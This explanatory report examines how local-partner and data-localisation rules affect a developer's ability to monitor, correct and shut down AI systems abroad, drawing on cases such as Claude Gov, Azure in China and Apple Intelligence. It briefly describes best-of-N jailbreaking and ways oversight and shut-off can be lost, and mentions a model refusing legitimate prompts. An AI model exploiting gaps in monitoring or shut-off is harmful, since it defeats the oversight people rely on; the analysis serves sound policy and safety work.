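# Local-partner and local-presence rules for AI systems deployed abroad, and their effect on the developer's control

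## Monitoring: what the developer can see when data and operators stay in the host country

An AI developer, the company that trains a model, may offer it in countries that require a local firm to run the service, data to stay inside the border or someone there to answer to the authorities. Some customers ask for similar arrangements even where no law requires them. Either can reduce the developer's ability to monitor the system, correct it and shut it down.

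To monitor an AI system in use, a developer needs access to users' prompts and the model's outputs, or at least summaries of them. A popular model handles too many exchanges for staff to read, so the developer also needs classifiers, which are automatic systems that score exchanges for signs of misuse or malfunction. It needs records that last long enough to compare odd exchanges that occur weeks apart. It also needs people who are allowed to open flagged records and determine whether each one shows an attack, a fault or a harmless request, such as a chemistry student's question.

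A local-presence rule (a requirement that data, servers, staff or a legally responsible person be in the host country, where people use the system) can take away part of the developer's view and leave the rest in place. A law on where data is stored has a different effect from a rule that a domestic firm must run the service. The evidence below suggests that the developer's view depends more on who runs the servers than on which country they are in.

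### What a developer collects when it sets the terms

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has stated fairly plainly what it wants to see. Since 9 June 2026, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it has required every prompt and output for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5, to be retained for 30 days. The rule reached business customers that had previously used Claude under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider keeps nothing after answering a request. No law required the change. Anthropic made retention a condition of using the new models, and customers that objected could stay on older ones.

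The stated reason is that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. A classifier that judges each request alone and then discards it cannot detect the series. Anthropic cites state espionage and data extortion as larger cases of the same problem.

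This is about as much as a developer gets to see, and it is more limited than it sounds. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. When an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. When customers reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud provider holds the retained records rather than Anthropic. Even in an ordinary commercial product, then, the right to analyse records was already separate from where they were stored.

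Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list that includes Fable 5.2 from 9 November, shows that the default still applied in late 2026. It sets a minimum retention period of 30 days and offers eligible customers a temporary exemption. Real-time classifiers apply to all traffic, including that of exempt customers. The exemption is an interim step towards a design in which the customer holds the records, which is directly relevant to whether a developer can monitor a system whose data never leave the host country.

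### Claude Gov: a working monitor that the developer cannot read

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains the best public description of what a developer sees when someone else operates its model. It covers Claude Gov, a family of Claude models for American national-security users, which the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) has used since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Details of the arrangement became public because the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early 2026, partly on the ground that the company might disable or alter its model during a military operation. Anthropic sued, and on 27 August 2026 the court ruled for the company on most of its claims.

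The developer can see very little. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a reduced monitor that records a risk score for prompts but cannot intervene or change what the model does. Anthropic cannot read the scores or the department's prompts. The usage policy for this work forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but it bound the department only by contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used the model.

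The case is instructive because most of the parts of a monitoring system are present. A classifier scores prompts, and the system records the scores. But the monitoring does not extend beyond the operator, and only the operator can start an investigation.

The developer has to rely on what customers choose to tell it. Anthropic stated in its declaration that, apart from the dispute over usage restrictions, government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance. That may well be accurate, but customers report the faults that annoy them. The same order describes how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, found that it refused some legitimate prompts. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with its partners and the government to fix it. Customers complain about refusals, but not about wrong outputs that seem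 plausible or uses they would rather not discuss.

According to Anthropic's sworn account, the department and outside cloud providers test each new model, partly with prompts that imitate its intended work, and approve it before operational use. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to feedback and requests. A deployed model does not change, so any improvement requires a new model and another round of approval. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is deployed.

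Testing before use therefore has to find many of the faults that the developer would otherwise find by observing the system in use, and it is bad at finding rare ones. If a fault appears once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a one per cent chance of triggering it.

This description of the technical facts is reasonably well supported, although it rests on declarations by Anthropic's own Chief Science Officer and Head of Public Sector. The company had an obvious interest in showing that it had no hidden access, and the court was deciding on written filings and had not inspected any servers. But the government, which had every incentive to contradict the account, offered no evidence against it and dropped the claim that Anthropic could reach deployed models.

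Claude Gov isolates the technical effect of operator control, but it is not evidence about foreign law. It runs for the government of Anthropic's own country, and the arrangement came with a government purchase, not a local-presence rule. A local operator abroad, meaning a host-country firm that itself runs the servers or the service, could cause the same loss of visibility for the developer with the same architecture, whether a statute required its involvement or the developer chose it as a business partner.

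### Tesla in China: the data stay, and so does the developer

For Tesla's driver-assistance system, Chinese restrictions keep the vehicle data in China, but Tesla itself holds the data there.

In May 2021 Tesla announced that it had set up a data centre in China and would store in the country all data from cars sold on the mainland. 林 (2026), in *特斯拉V14在华开启推送，FSD这次终于来了？*, a report for Tencent's car news desk, adds that the Shanghai centre was complete that October and that observers widely took it as preparation for bringing in Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance software. The state also restricts sending data abroad. According to Gasgoo's *Tesla Establishes AI Training Center in China, Escalating Autonomous Driving Localization Battle*, anyone who wants to provide geographic data overseas must go through strict approval, a map review and a security assessment.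 Gasgoo is a trade outlet, and its account leaves the exact scope of the law uncertain, including whether a two-line fault report from a car would count as restricted data.

The restriction hurt training most. On an earnings call in January 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that China would not let the company send training video out of the country. He added, "The U.S. government won't let us do training in China" (Fortune, 2025). Tesla's cars were filming Chinese roads every day, but the company could not use the footage on its main training computers in Texas. Instead, it trained on videos of Chinese streets that it found on the internet. Semafor's *Tesla 'in a bind' over China plans as earnings disappoint* (2025) gave the same explanation, but both reports rely on Musk's remarks, and he had a slow Chinese launch to explain.

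Tesla responded by bringing its engineers and computing to the data in China. Teslarati, citing a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost based on unnamed sources, said that engineers from the American headquarters travelled to China to help adapt the software, so that no training data had to cross the border. A training centre in Lingang, a district of Shanghai, began work in February 2026. Tesla's vice-president Tao told Gasgoo that the company's "assisted driving data does not need to leave the country" and that it now trained locally. It is unclear how the centre can be reconciled with the American restriction that Musk had described a year earlier.

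Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, judged that data localisation, the requirement to keep certain data inside the country, had until then effectively cancelled the advantage Tesla gets elsewhere from its large fleet. Local training started nearly five years after the storage pledge. Localisation cannot explain all of that gap, since Tesla was also waiting for regulators to approve the product.

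Tesla released a first, weaker version of the software in February 2025, and a free trial the following month ended early. On 4 December 2026 it began rolling out a fuller version. Reuters, in *Tesla déploie une mise à jour de ses systèmes d'aide*, called this a significant regulatory step and said the product is named Tesla Assisted Driving at the request of the Chinese authorities. TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026) cautioned that the system still requires constant driver supervision and that the rollout does not establish that China has granted the broader approval Musk hoped to get that month. The local data arrangement appears to be intact as of late 2026. In August, according to TechNode, a Tesla insider denied claims that the company had emptied the Shanghai data centre and withdrawn its team.

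This does not prove that Tesla can monitor its Chinese cars as well as its American ones, because the public reports concern training video, not fault monitoring. But an engineer employed by Tesla in Shanghai can presumably look at what a car recorded before a bad lane change. Nobody at Anthropic can do the equivalent for Claude Gov, although it runs in Anthropic's own country. A storage rule that lets the developer keep its own staff and computers beside the data takes money and time to follow and divides the evidence by country, but a rule that hands operation to someone else can leave the developer unable to monitor the system at all.

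### How long a rare fault stays hidden

Keeping a country's logs separate can delay the discovery of rare faults. Suppose, hypothetically, that a fault appears once in a million conversations and engineers need ten cases to recognise it as a single fault. If the developer can analyse 50 million conversations a day together, it sees the fault 50 times a day and has ten cases in just under five hours. If one country keeps a separate log of 500,000 conversations a day, the fault appears there every second day, and collecting ten cases from that log takes 20 days.

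In general, the average wait equals *k* / (*p* × *n*), where *k* is the number of cases needed, *p* the chance of the fault in any one conversation and *n* the number of conversations a day. If the cases occur independently, the wait for ten cases in the national log will be between about 11 and 31 days 90% of the time. Near the upper end of that range, a log that deletes its contents after 30 days may lose the first case before the tenth arrives. In a country with half as much traffic, a 30-day log would hold seven or eight cases on average, so its readers would usually have fewer than ten.

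Closing one country's logs does little to hide a fault that occurs everywhere. The developer still has 49.5 million conversations from other places and finds the fault in roughly the same five hours, though it cannot confirm that the closed country has the problem too. Detection slows as more countries close their logs. If the 50 million conversations were split into a hundred equal national logs, the first log to reach ten cases would typically take about eight days. By then the fault would have occurred nearly 400 times around the world.

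Each country could instead keep its conversations and send the developer a short report whenever a local classifier detects the fault, giving the fault type, the model version and the time. If the classifiers catch every case, the wait drops back to five hours. If they catch half the cases, the wait is about ten hours, and if they catch one in ten, it is two days. The classifiers would have to miss 99 cases in 100 before pooled reports became as slow as a perfect review of one country's log.

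| What someone can examine in one place | Cases seen per day | Average wait for ten cases |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations, 50 million a day | 50 | 4.8 hours |
| One national log, 500,000 a day | 0.5 | 20 days |
| Fault reports from all countries, half of cases caught | 25 | 9.6 hours |
| Fault reports from all countries, one case in ten caught | 5 | 2 days |
| All conversations, but the fault occurs in one country only | 0.5 | 20 days |
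| All conversations, but the fault occurs in four such countries | 2 | 5 days |

False alarms weaken this result somewhat. At this scale, a classifier that wrongly flags only one conversation in 100,000 sends the developer 500 false reports a day, along with at most 50 true ones. If the reports give only a category, the developer cannot tell which are true. Across a hundred countries, though, the reports average five or six a day per country, which one person with access to the records could check in a morning. This is a decent reason to have investigators in each country, whoever employs them.

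The more serious problem is that a classifier finds only what it has been trained to find. The developer wanted ten cases because nobody yet knew what the fault was, and a fault with no field on the report form will not be reported. Looser signals, such as "the user complained" or "the model contradicted itself", would catch some new faults but raise many more false alarms. Probably the only good way to find a problem no one has thought of is for a person to read the conversations.

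Pooling helps much less in detecting a fault specific to one country, as the table's last two rows show. Suppose the model misreads a term in one country's tenancy law once in every million conversations there. The other 49.5 million conversations contribute no cases, so the wait is still 20 days, and in the pooled data the fault looks like a one-in-100-million event, which is easier to dismiss as noise. If four countries of the same size share the law or the language, pooling their traffic cuts the wait to five days. Local knowledge can help about as much, since a reader who knows the tenancy law might need only three cases, which would take six days on average to collect. A well-staffed national monitor could therefore do better than the developer's own at detecting faults of this kind.

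### Whether safety signals can leave without the data

Host countries and customers have good reasons for wanting the records near them. Prompts contain medical histories, legal strategy and unpublished accounts. Cars film passers-by and the outsides of military bases. A single store of every country's traffic is an attractive target for thieves, and the developer's home country may demand access to it, which the developer would have to grant. Businesses raised similar objections to Anthropic's 30-day rule without prompting from any host government. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and that their own reviewers already have the training and clearance to see such material. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention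 Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* names sovereignty as another requirement that made developer-held records a problem.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, answered these objections in the late summer of 2026 with designs that try to separate safety signals from customers' content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which came first, on 19 August, describes a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer's content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. When they find one, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity, while the customer receives the full alert and may share more to appeal or help an investigation. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible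 child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compares the plan with Anthropic's retention rule, which was then in force without the exemption added later.

Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep activity records in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, while Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. The systems send flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them. The design requires no review by Anthropic employees.

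Separation looks feasible for known kinds of misuse. The two companies had argued that judging exchanges one at a time was not enough, and both now propose to compare exchanges over time without their own staff reading them. But the evidence comes from the companies' own descriptions of products that were new or not yet generally available in the autumn of 2026, and it does not establish how much detection is lost under these designs. Alerts can also reveal sensitive information. Even without seeing the prompt, a recipient can learn a good deal from a severe biological-weapons flag attached to a named ministry.

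The designs differ in who is told about a problem, which matters a great deal abroad. Sending flags to the customer works well when the customer is the victim, as when someone steals a bank's credentials and runs an attack through its account, but badly when the customer is misusing the model. If the customer were a local operator, the firm, or a government pressuring it, would receive the warnings about its own conduct. OpenAI's design at least gives the developer a category and a severity it can act on. Anthropic's announcement does not specify what Anthropic itself receives, although its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to customers under the temporary exemption.

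Both designs also depend on a connection to the developer and on developer software that reads the content wherever it is stored. A host country would have to trust that software to send out only what the developer claims, or insist on inspecting it. A smaller local partner, meaning a domestic firm with which the developer works in the host country, may also struggle with the set-up, because under OpenAI's documentation customers must configure their own storage and meet other technical requirements. A system with no link to its developer cannot send it alerts. Claude Gov already has risk scores that could in principle serve as alerts, so it mainly lacks a connection for sending them and an operator willing to allow one.

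The developers chose both designs to keep customers who would not hand over their records, and no host-country law required either one. A data-localisation law could allow the same compromise, keeping conversations in the country while letting alerts go abroad, but its drafters would have to treat an alert separately from the data it came from. They would also need to decide who inside the country may open the original record when an alert is not enough, and whether that person may describe the fault to the developer.

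## Correction: how a fix reaches a system run by a local partner

After learning of a fault, a developer still has to get a fix onto the affected machines. If a local operator runs those machines, the developer may finish the fix and then have to wait for the operator to install it. The update path is the series of steps that a new version or fix passes through before it runs in the host country. A local-presence rule can add people to that path who may delay or reject the fix.

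The developer can fix a fault by retraining the model. It can also leave the model unchanged and edit the standing instructions that the software places before every conversation, adjust a classifier that blocks certain requests, or switch off the faulty feature until it has something better. Retraining is the slowest fix and the hardest to check, because a model that has learned to stop giving one wrong answer may start giving others in areas nobody thought to retest. Editing an instruction can take minutes, but if the host country's rules require approval for any change to the service, the edit may wait as long for approval as a new model would.

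### From a finished fix to a working one

The developer first builds and tests the fix. Nobody abroad can delay this stage unless, to reproduce the fault, the developer needs records that only the local operator has. The developer then signs the new version with a code that only its private key can produce, so the operator can check where the file came from and reject it if it has been forged or altered. The signature does not force the operator to install the update.

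A fix usually arrives as a download. If the system has no network link to its developer (a disconnected deployment), somebody has to carry the files in. The developer's home government could stop the transfer by restricting exports of the model.

The local partner then tries the version on its own test machines. The partner may refuse the fix because it breaks something else, costs more to run or removes a function that customers like. A regulator must also approve the change where the law requires it. After installation, the developer needs to know that the fix works and that every server is running it. Telemetry, the logs and signals that a running system sends back, is stronger evidence of this than an email from the operator.

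If a fix proves worse than the fault, someone has to restore the old version. A developer can do that on its own servers, but when a local partner operates the system, the developer may only be able to ask the partner to do it. An operator that can reverse updates can also reverse a good one, restoring a version the developer considers dangerous. The local operator of Google Cloud Dedicated, one of Google's cloud services, can reverse updates.

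Exposure time is the sum of the delays at each step, counted from when the developer recognises the fault. The day counts in this table are hypothetical and only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Step | Who can delay or refuse it | Days if the developer runs the system | Days with a local operator and a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Developer | 2 | 2 |
| Test | Developer | 1 | 1 |
| Sign and transfer | Developer, or its home government | 0 | 1 |
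| Partner's review | Local partner | 0 | 7 |
| Regulator's approval | Host-country regulator | 0 | 21 |
| Installation | Whoever runs the servers | 1 | 2 |
| Confirmation | Whoever holds the logs | 0 | 1 |
| **Exposure time** | | **4** | **35** |

The regulator accounts for 21 of the 31 extra days. If the partner and the regulator reviewed the fix at the same time, only the longer review would count, and the total would drop to 28 days. If the regulator instead accepted a notice after installation, with no prior approval, the total would drop to 14 days. Rejections would add time. If the regulator turned down one submission in five at the end of its review, and the developer had to start again from the beginning each time, the average would be 43 days.

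The time taken to find the fault adds to this delay. In the earlier hypothetical example, a fault specific to one country took 20 days to recognise, so users there would be affected for 55 days in total.

The later days of the delay can also be more dangerous than the first ones. Once the developer has corrected the system everywhere else, an attacker can look for prompts that have stopped working there and use them on the partner's uncorrected system. In the table's example, the attacker would have 31 days to do so.

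### Azure in China: Microsoft writes the software and 21Vianet runs it

A local company has operated Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in China for more than a decade. Microsoft explained in a white paper for customers entering the country that a cloud provider needs telecommunications permits, and that only locally registered companies with less than 50% foreign investment can apply for them. Caixin Global's *Microsoft, 21Vianet Extend China Cloud Partnership* (2018) gives much the same explanation for such partnerships and dates this one to 2014. Microsoft could choose its partner, but by its own account it could not lawfully run the service itself.

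The partner is 21Vianet, a Chinese data-centre company. Microsoft's *Intune operated by 21Vianet in China* states that the Chinese cloud is physically separate from the rest of Azure and that "Microsoft doesn't operate the service itself." 21Vianet runs the data centres and handles subscriptions, billing and support, using technology it licenses from Microsoft.

A fix to Azure therefore starts at Microsoft and presumably needs 21Vianet to install it. Microsoft states publicly who operates the cloud, but not whether its own engineers may log in to the Chinese servers, whether 21Vianet may refuse an update, or how quickly it must install one. These points depend largely on the licence, which could require 21Vianet to install urgent security fixes within a day or let it take as long as it likes.

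The evidence is better on how far the Chinese service lags in features. Microsoft acknowledges a "feature parity gap" between Azure in China and Azure elsewhere, and says it is narrowing. Yet 21Vianet, on its customer help page *General Inquiries*, promises Chinese customers "exactly the same user experiences and service level" as customers in other places.

Some of the missing features are tools for finding faults and delivering fixes. The Chinese version of Intune, which employers use to manage and update their staff's phones and computers, lacks two analytics tools and Windows Autopilot, which sets up new computers. It also cannot connect to outside products that detect threats on phones. Microsoft notes that Azure Monitor does not integrate in China with Container Apps, a service for running customers' software. Azure Machine Learning, which customers use to build and run their own models,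 is available in only one region of the Chinese cloud, China East 2, according to 21Vianet. Customers in China can therefore find it harder to confirm that their own software is working, regardless of what Microsoft can see.

Still, a missing feature is poor evidence that security fixes arrive late. Microsoft may have held a product back because few Chinese customers wanted it, or because Chinese law required a different version. Some delays are unrelated to the operator. For example, Intune's Android app normally relies on Google services that are unavailable in China, and without them some tasks can take up to eight hours. The missing features suggest that new products tend to arrive later under this arrangement, but they don't show how much later an urgent fix would arrive.

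Microsoft at one time offered OpenAI's models to customers in China without giving its local partner, 21Vianet, a role in updates. In July 2024, when OpenAI was about to block Chinese users from its own service, a Microsoft spokesperson said that eligible customers in China could still reach the models through Azure because the models ran in regions outside China, OODA Loop reported. Under that arrangement, a correction reaches Chinese customers as soon as Microsoft installs it abroad, without 21Vianet's approval. However, the customers' prompts have to leave the country, which many local-presence rules exist to prevent. Microsoft's current list of differences has no entry for the OpenAI service, so it does not show whether this route is still open or whether 21Vianet now offers the models itself.

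### Apple Intelligence in China: approvals, a borrowed model and a filter

Apple Intelligence is the set of AI features that Apple builds into its phones and computers. Apple distributes the iPhone's operating system itself, without an intermediary like 21Vianet. In China, however, it works through a series of approvals and, for some functions, a Chinese company's model.

Chinese law requires a provider to get a generative AI model through a security evaluation and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the model to users, according to The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval*. The Straits Times' *Apple gets long-awaited approval for Alibaba-powered iPhone AI tools in China* reports that the regulator put Apple's service on its list of approved providers on 15 July 2026.

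That was not enough for a launch. In October a second authority, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, cleared models from the Chinese technology company Alibaba for use on Apple's handsets. Engadget's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* takes this from the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns, but the state-run Global Times' *Apple rolls out beta update with Apple Intelligence for Chinese mainland market* reports the same approval. Apple released a test version to developers on 4 November. On 2 December the general release was still to come, and Apple was promising it for that month, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026). *Apple iOS 27.3* (2026), from the German site mobiFlip, gives 14 December as the expected date, but this is the site's own guess from Apple's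 usual schedule.

Apple's features had been technically ready for months by the end of March 2026, according to Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, cited by The Next Web. Registration came three and a half months later, and general release was due about five months after that. Part of this delay came from Apple's own release schedule, and the dates are for a first approval. A regulator that has already examined a system might approve a small correction in days.

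The important question is whether the government has to examine the correction at all, and there is little public evidence on it. ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026), a repost of a MacRumors article that draws on Bloomberg, states that Apple must let the Chinese government approve ongoing updates to the AI models. It gives no deadline for approval and doesn't define an update. If every change to the model itself counts, each retrained version needs the approval described in the table above. If only major versions count, most corrections could go out as quickly as elsewhere.

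#### Whose model needs fixing

Accounts also differ on whose model runs on the phone, and the answer determines who can fix it. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* reports that Alibaba confirmed to Reuters in July that its Qwen models would power functions on Apple's devices in China, including text and image generation. Apple's announcement at the end of October said it had worked with Alibaba to build Qwen into some functions, according to Adnkronos' *Apple Intelligence arriva in Cina con iOS 27.3*. ABC Color's *Apple comienza a probar su inteligencia artificial en China* (2026) cites Apple as explaining that users choose whether to turn Qwen on and must agree before the phone sends it information. The article adds that Qwen handles tasks that Apple's own models cannot.

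Other claims rest on unnamed sources. Three told Reuters in August that Apple had trained its own language model for China with Alibaba's support. Neither company answered requests for comment, according to The Indian Express' *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba’s support*, which carries the Reuters report. A single unnamed source told Reuters that the Chinese search company Baidu also supplies a model. Global Times noted that some testers in November found that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, still answered questions with Baidu search results, but a phone can show those results without using Baidu's AI.

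9to5Mac wrote that Chinese law permits only Chinese models. That appears to conflict with the Reuters account and with Global Times, which described the product as running on generative models that Apple built. Most likely, Apple's own model handles the basic functions and Qwen handles the optional extras, but Baidu's role is uncertain.

On that reading, Apple can correct only part of what its users see. If its own model summarises an email wrongly, Apple can retrain the model and release the new version after whatever approval the government requires. If Qwen gives a dangerous answer about a photograph, Apple is in roughly the position of a customer. It can report the fault to Alibaba and perhaps remove the option, but only Alibaba, a host-country firm, can retrain Qwen.

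#### A filter with its own updates

Another piece of local software may change what the model's users see. In February 2025 Bloomberg reported that Alibaba was building a system for the phone that would analyse and modify Apple's models and filter content as the government directed, without users knowing. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report* describes it as an intermediary layer. TechNode later reported that code in the fifth test version of iOS 27 contained text about a local company's "security mechanism", which the phone would download and update automatically. The text did not name the company, and it indicated that the phone would process requests itself without sending them to Apple or the local provider.

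If this mechanism is the filter that Bloomberg described, updates can reach the phone by a second route. A change to the filter could alter the answers users get without any change to Apple's model. Apple might test a correction with one version of the filter while users run it with another. The arrangement could also help, since whoever maintains the filter could block a harmful answer while Apple's retrained model waits for approval. Apple's code does not show who approves changes to the filter, or whether Apple can refuse one.

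#### The accidental release

An error on 31 March 2026 gave some idea of how much Apple can do without anyone's permission. Early that morning, some iPhone users in mainland China found Apple Intelligence in their settings. The entry soon disappeared, and people who had already downloaded the model lost access to it, according to City News Service's *Apple Says Chinese Mainland iPhone AI Rollout Not Official* (2026). Apple blamed a software glitch and said that a real launch would depend on regulatory approval. Users posted screenshots in which the system named Baidu's ERNIE as its model, but this is weak evidence of Baidu's role because language models often misidentify themselves.

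You Yunting, a Shanghai lawyer, told The Next Web that even a brief, unintended release could expose Apple to penalties. So the approval rule seems to have worked through the threat of punishment. No technical lock kept the features off the phones, and Apple apparently could withdraw them without a partner's or regulator's help. Apple could probably switch off a faulty feature in China well before it could get a corrected one approved. But this happened before the October approvals and the November test version, and the final product may divide control differently. The regulator also had good reason to welcome this withdrawal.

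### OpenAI for Germany: three companies on one update path

In one German case, buyers' requirements seem to matter more than a law. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI (2025) and the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for public-sector employees that they planned to launch in 2026. SAP's subsidiary Delos Cloud is to support it with a sovereign cloud that runs on Microsoft's Azure technology. A sovereign cloud is built so that a country or its firms, not the foreign supplier, control data and operations. The companies cite no statute requiring a German operator. They present the design as a way to meet the public sector's data sovereignty, security and legal standards, so the use of a German operator is closest to a condition of purchase.

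The announcement leaves out how a new version of the model would arrive, who would approve it and how soon Delos would have to install it. The division of work points to a complication that neither Chinese case has in quite this form. OpenAI supplies the model, Microsoft the platform underneath it, and Delos, an SAP company, the cloud in which both run. If a corrected model needed a newer version of the platform, users would have to wait for Microsoft's software to reach Delos as well, even if OpenAI had delivered its fix promptly.

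Limited computing capacity could also delay a fix. SAP planned to expand Delos to 4,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models. To change versions without interrupting the service, an operator usually runs the old and new ones side by side for a while. If its stock of chips is fixed, it has to free some of them for the second copy. If the service were already using nearly all its chips, Delos might reasonably put off the change until a quieter week.

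As customers, German public bodies can write a maximum installation time for fixes into the contract, with a shorter limit for urgent fixes and a duty to report which version is running. An iPhone user in Shanghai can't set such terms. Whether the German contracts include them matters more for correction than the operator's nationality.

### Ten operators and one fix

A developer that works in many countries may need many local operators to agree to install each fix. Suppose there are ten operators, one per country, and each independently has a 0.9 probability of installing a fix within a week. On average, nine will have installed it by then, but the probability that all ten have is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. For about two fixes in three, at least one country will still be running the faulty version after a week.

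Operators that miss the first week may still finish soon after. If each remaining operator has the same 90% chance of finishing in each later week, the probability that all ten have finished rises to about 0.90 after two weeks and 0.99 after three. But a developer that wanted a 90% chance of all ten finishing in the first week would need each operator to have about a 99% chance of doing so.

In practice, several operators may share a software supplier or a public holiday, and then they tend to be late together. This raises the chance that all ten finish on time, to at most 90% if they always meet or miss the deadline together, but in that case a missed deadline leaves all ten countries exposed at once.

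The harm from one operator installing a fix late depends on the fault. If the model gives bad tax advice, only people in that operator's country are affected. If the fault lets people extract help with a cyberattack, anyone who can get an account there can use that help against targets anywhere, so everyone stays exposed until the last operator installs the fix.

Operators that update late also make later fixes harder to build. If three of the ten operators skip an update, the developer has to decide whether to correct and test the old version as well as the new one. A local partner that has modified the model adds another version, which the developer may be unable to test at all. Over a year or two, the developer can end up maintaining several versions that differ by country, and a correction that works in one may fail in another.

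### When the wait protects users

An operator could fairly argue that the partner's review is worth a week's delay, because updates can cause harm too. The developer tests for the users it knows best, while the partner knows the local language and law and the other software its customers run.

Apple's experience in China gives this reply some support. According to Gurman, the version Apple accidentally released in March relied on Google's reverse image search, even though China blocks Google's services. A Chinese reviewer would very likely have noticed that before anyone could download the feature, and would certainly have noticed that it lacked approval. In the November test version, Global Times reported overheating phones, network errors when users tried to log in to Qwen, and a Siri that sometimes ended a conversation after the user declined to use Qwen. Apple had about a month to deal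 with these problems before the general release. But it found them through its own public test, so a developer can get some of the benefit of waiting without giving anyone else a veto.

A review is worth its delay when it prevents more harm than it prolongs. As a rough test,

*p* × *c* × *D* > *h* × *d*

where *p* is the chance that an update is harmful, *c* the chance that the review catches it, *D* the harm a bad update does before somebody reverses it, *h* the daily harm from the fault awaiting correction, and *d* the length of the review in days. Suppose, again hypothetically, that one update in 50 is bad, that the review catches half of these, and that a bad update harms 1,000 people. The review then spares ten people per update on average. If the existing fault harms one person every second day, a seven-day review costs three or four people and is worth having. If criminals are using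 the fault to harm 20 people a day, the same review costs 140.

Reviewing an update before installing it is less useful when the operator can reverse the update quickly. If a quick return to the old version limits the harm from a bad update to 100 people instead of 1,000, the review spares only one person on average, and even the mild fault no longer justifies a week's wait. An operator that can try a new version on a few servers, watch it for a day and go back if something breaks may protect users better than one that studies the new version for a month. Claude Gov's customer, whose staff approve every new model before use, would lose some protection by switching to this approach, because people who plan military operations may be unable to tolerate even a day of bad answers.

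The test also depends on the reviewer looking for the kind of harm an update might do, but a regulator may be looking for something else. The Chinese evaluation covers sensitive political and social queries, according to The Next Web. If a developer retrains a model to stop it recommending a wrong drug dose, patients have to wait for a check on its political answers that does nothing for them. The regulator still has a reason to repeat the check, because retraining can change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. A correction made through a classifier or a standing instruction is less likely to do that, so it is harder to justify approving it on the same timetable as a new model.

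A host country could keep its power to approve new versions but let the operator install urgent fixes immediately. The developer would notify the regulator, which could review the fix and order it reversed. Developers would be tempted to call every change urgent, so the country could reserve the fast route for changes that only narrow what the system will do, such as a stricter filter or the removal of a feature. If the narrower version refuses legitimate requests, as Claude did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the operator can ask for the old version back, which the regulator has already approved.

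## Shutdown: who can stop the system and how fast

When a fault is dangerous and no fix is ready, the developer may want to stop the system. Stopping can be much faster than correcting the fault because nobody has to build or test anything first, but it also cuts off everyone who relies on the system, including people the fault would not have affected. A ministry that has built its casework around a foreign model will want a say in that decision. A local-presence rule can give the ministry a say by transferring the shut-off, the technical or contractual power to stop a running system, to a local party.

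### Ways to stop a system

Closing an account is the most selective method. The service's operator can cut off one customer within minutes without affecting others, if it knows which account to close. Removing a model from a cloud service requires the cloud company to act, and it affects everyone who uses the model through that service. Neither method stops a copy already running on a customer's own machines.

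An expiring licence or credential can stop a delivered copy, but only if its makers built the software not to run without a current one. The developer can end support without anyone's cooperation, but the software will keep running. The developer can also ask the operator to switch the system off, which works on any machine the operator controls if the operator agrees.

The host government can order the operator to stop the system and back the order with fines or police. Such an order works equally well on a machine with no network connection. It does not reach copies in other countries or copies the authorities do not know about.

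| Method | What it needs | Rough speed | Does it stop copies already delivered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts | Control of the accounts and knowledge of who uses them | Minutes | No |
| Removing the model from a cloud service | The cloud company's cooperation | Hours | No |
| Letting a licence or credential expire | Software built in advance to stop without renewal | 30 minutes to a year | Yes, unless the customer can bypass the check |
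| Ending support | The supplier's decision | Months or years, if ever | Not directly |
| Asking the operator | The operator's consent | Minutes, or never | Yes, those it runs |
| Host-government order | Legal power and somebody in the country to obey | Hours to months | Yes, those the authorities can find |

If a local firm runs the servers, control of the first two methods passes largely to that firm, and the host government can easily order it to shut the system down. The system may then be easier to stop than one run from abroad, but the developer loses the ability to stop it.

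### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch. Mythos 5 was the same model as Fable 5 without some of its safety limits, and was offered to a small group of vetted customers. Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled the servers for both, under ordinary commercial arrangements that no local-presence rule had shaped. The case therefore gives a rough measure of how fast a developer can shut down a system when it faces almost no obstacles.

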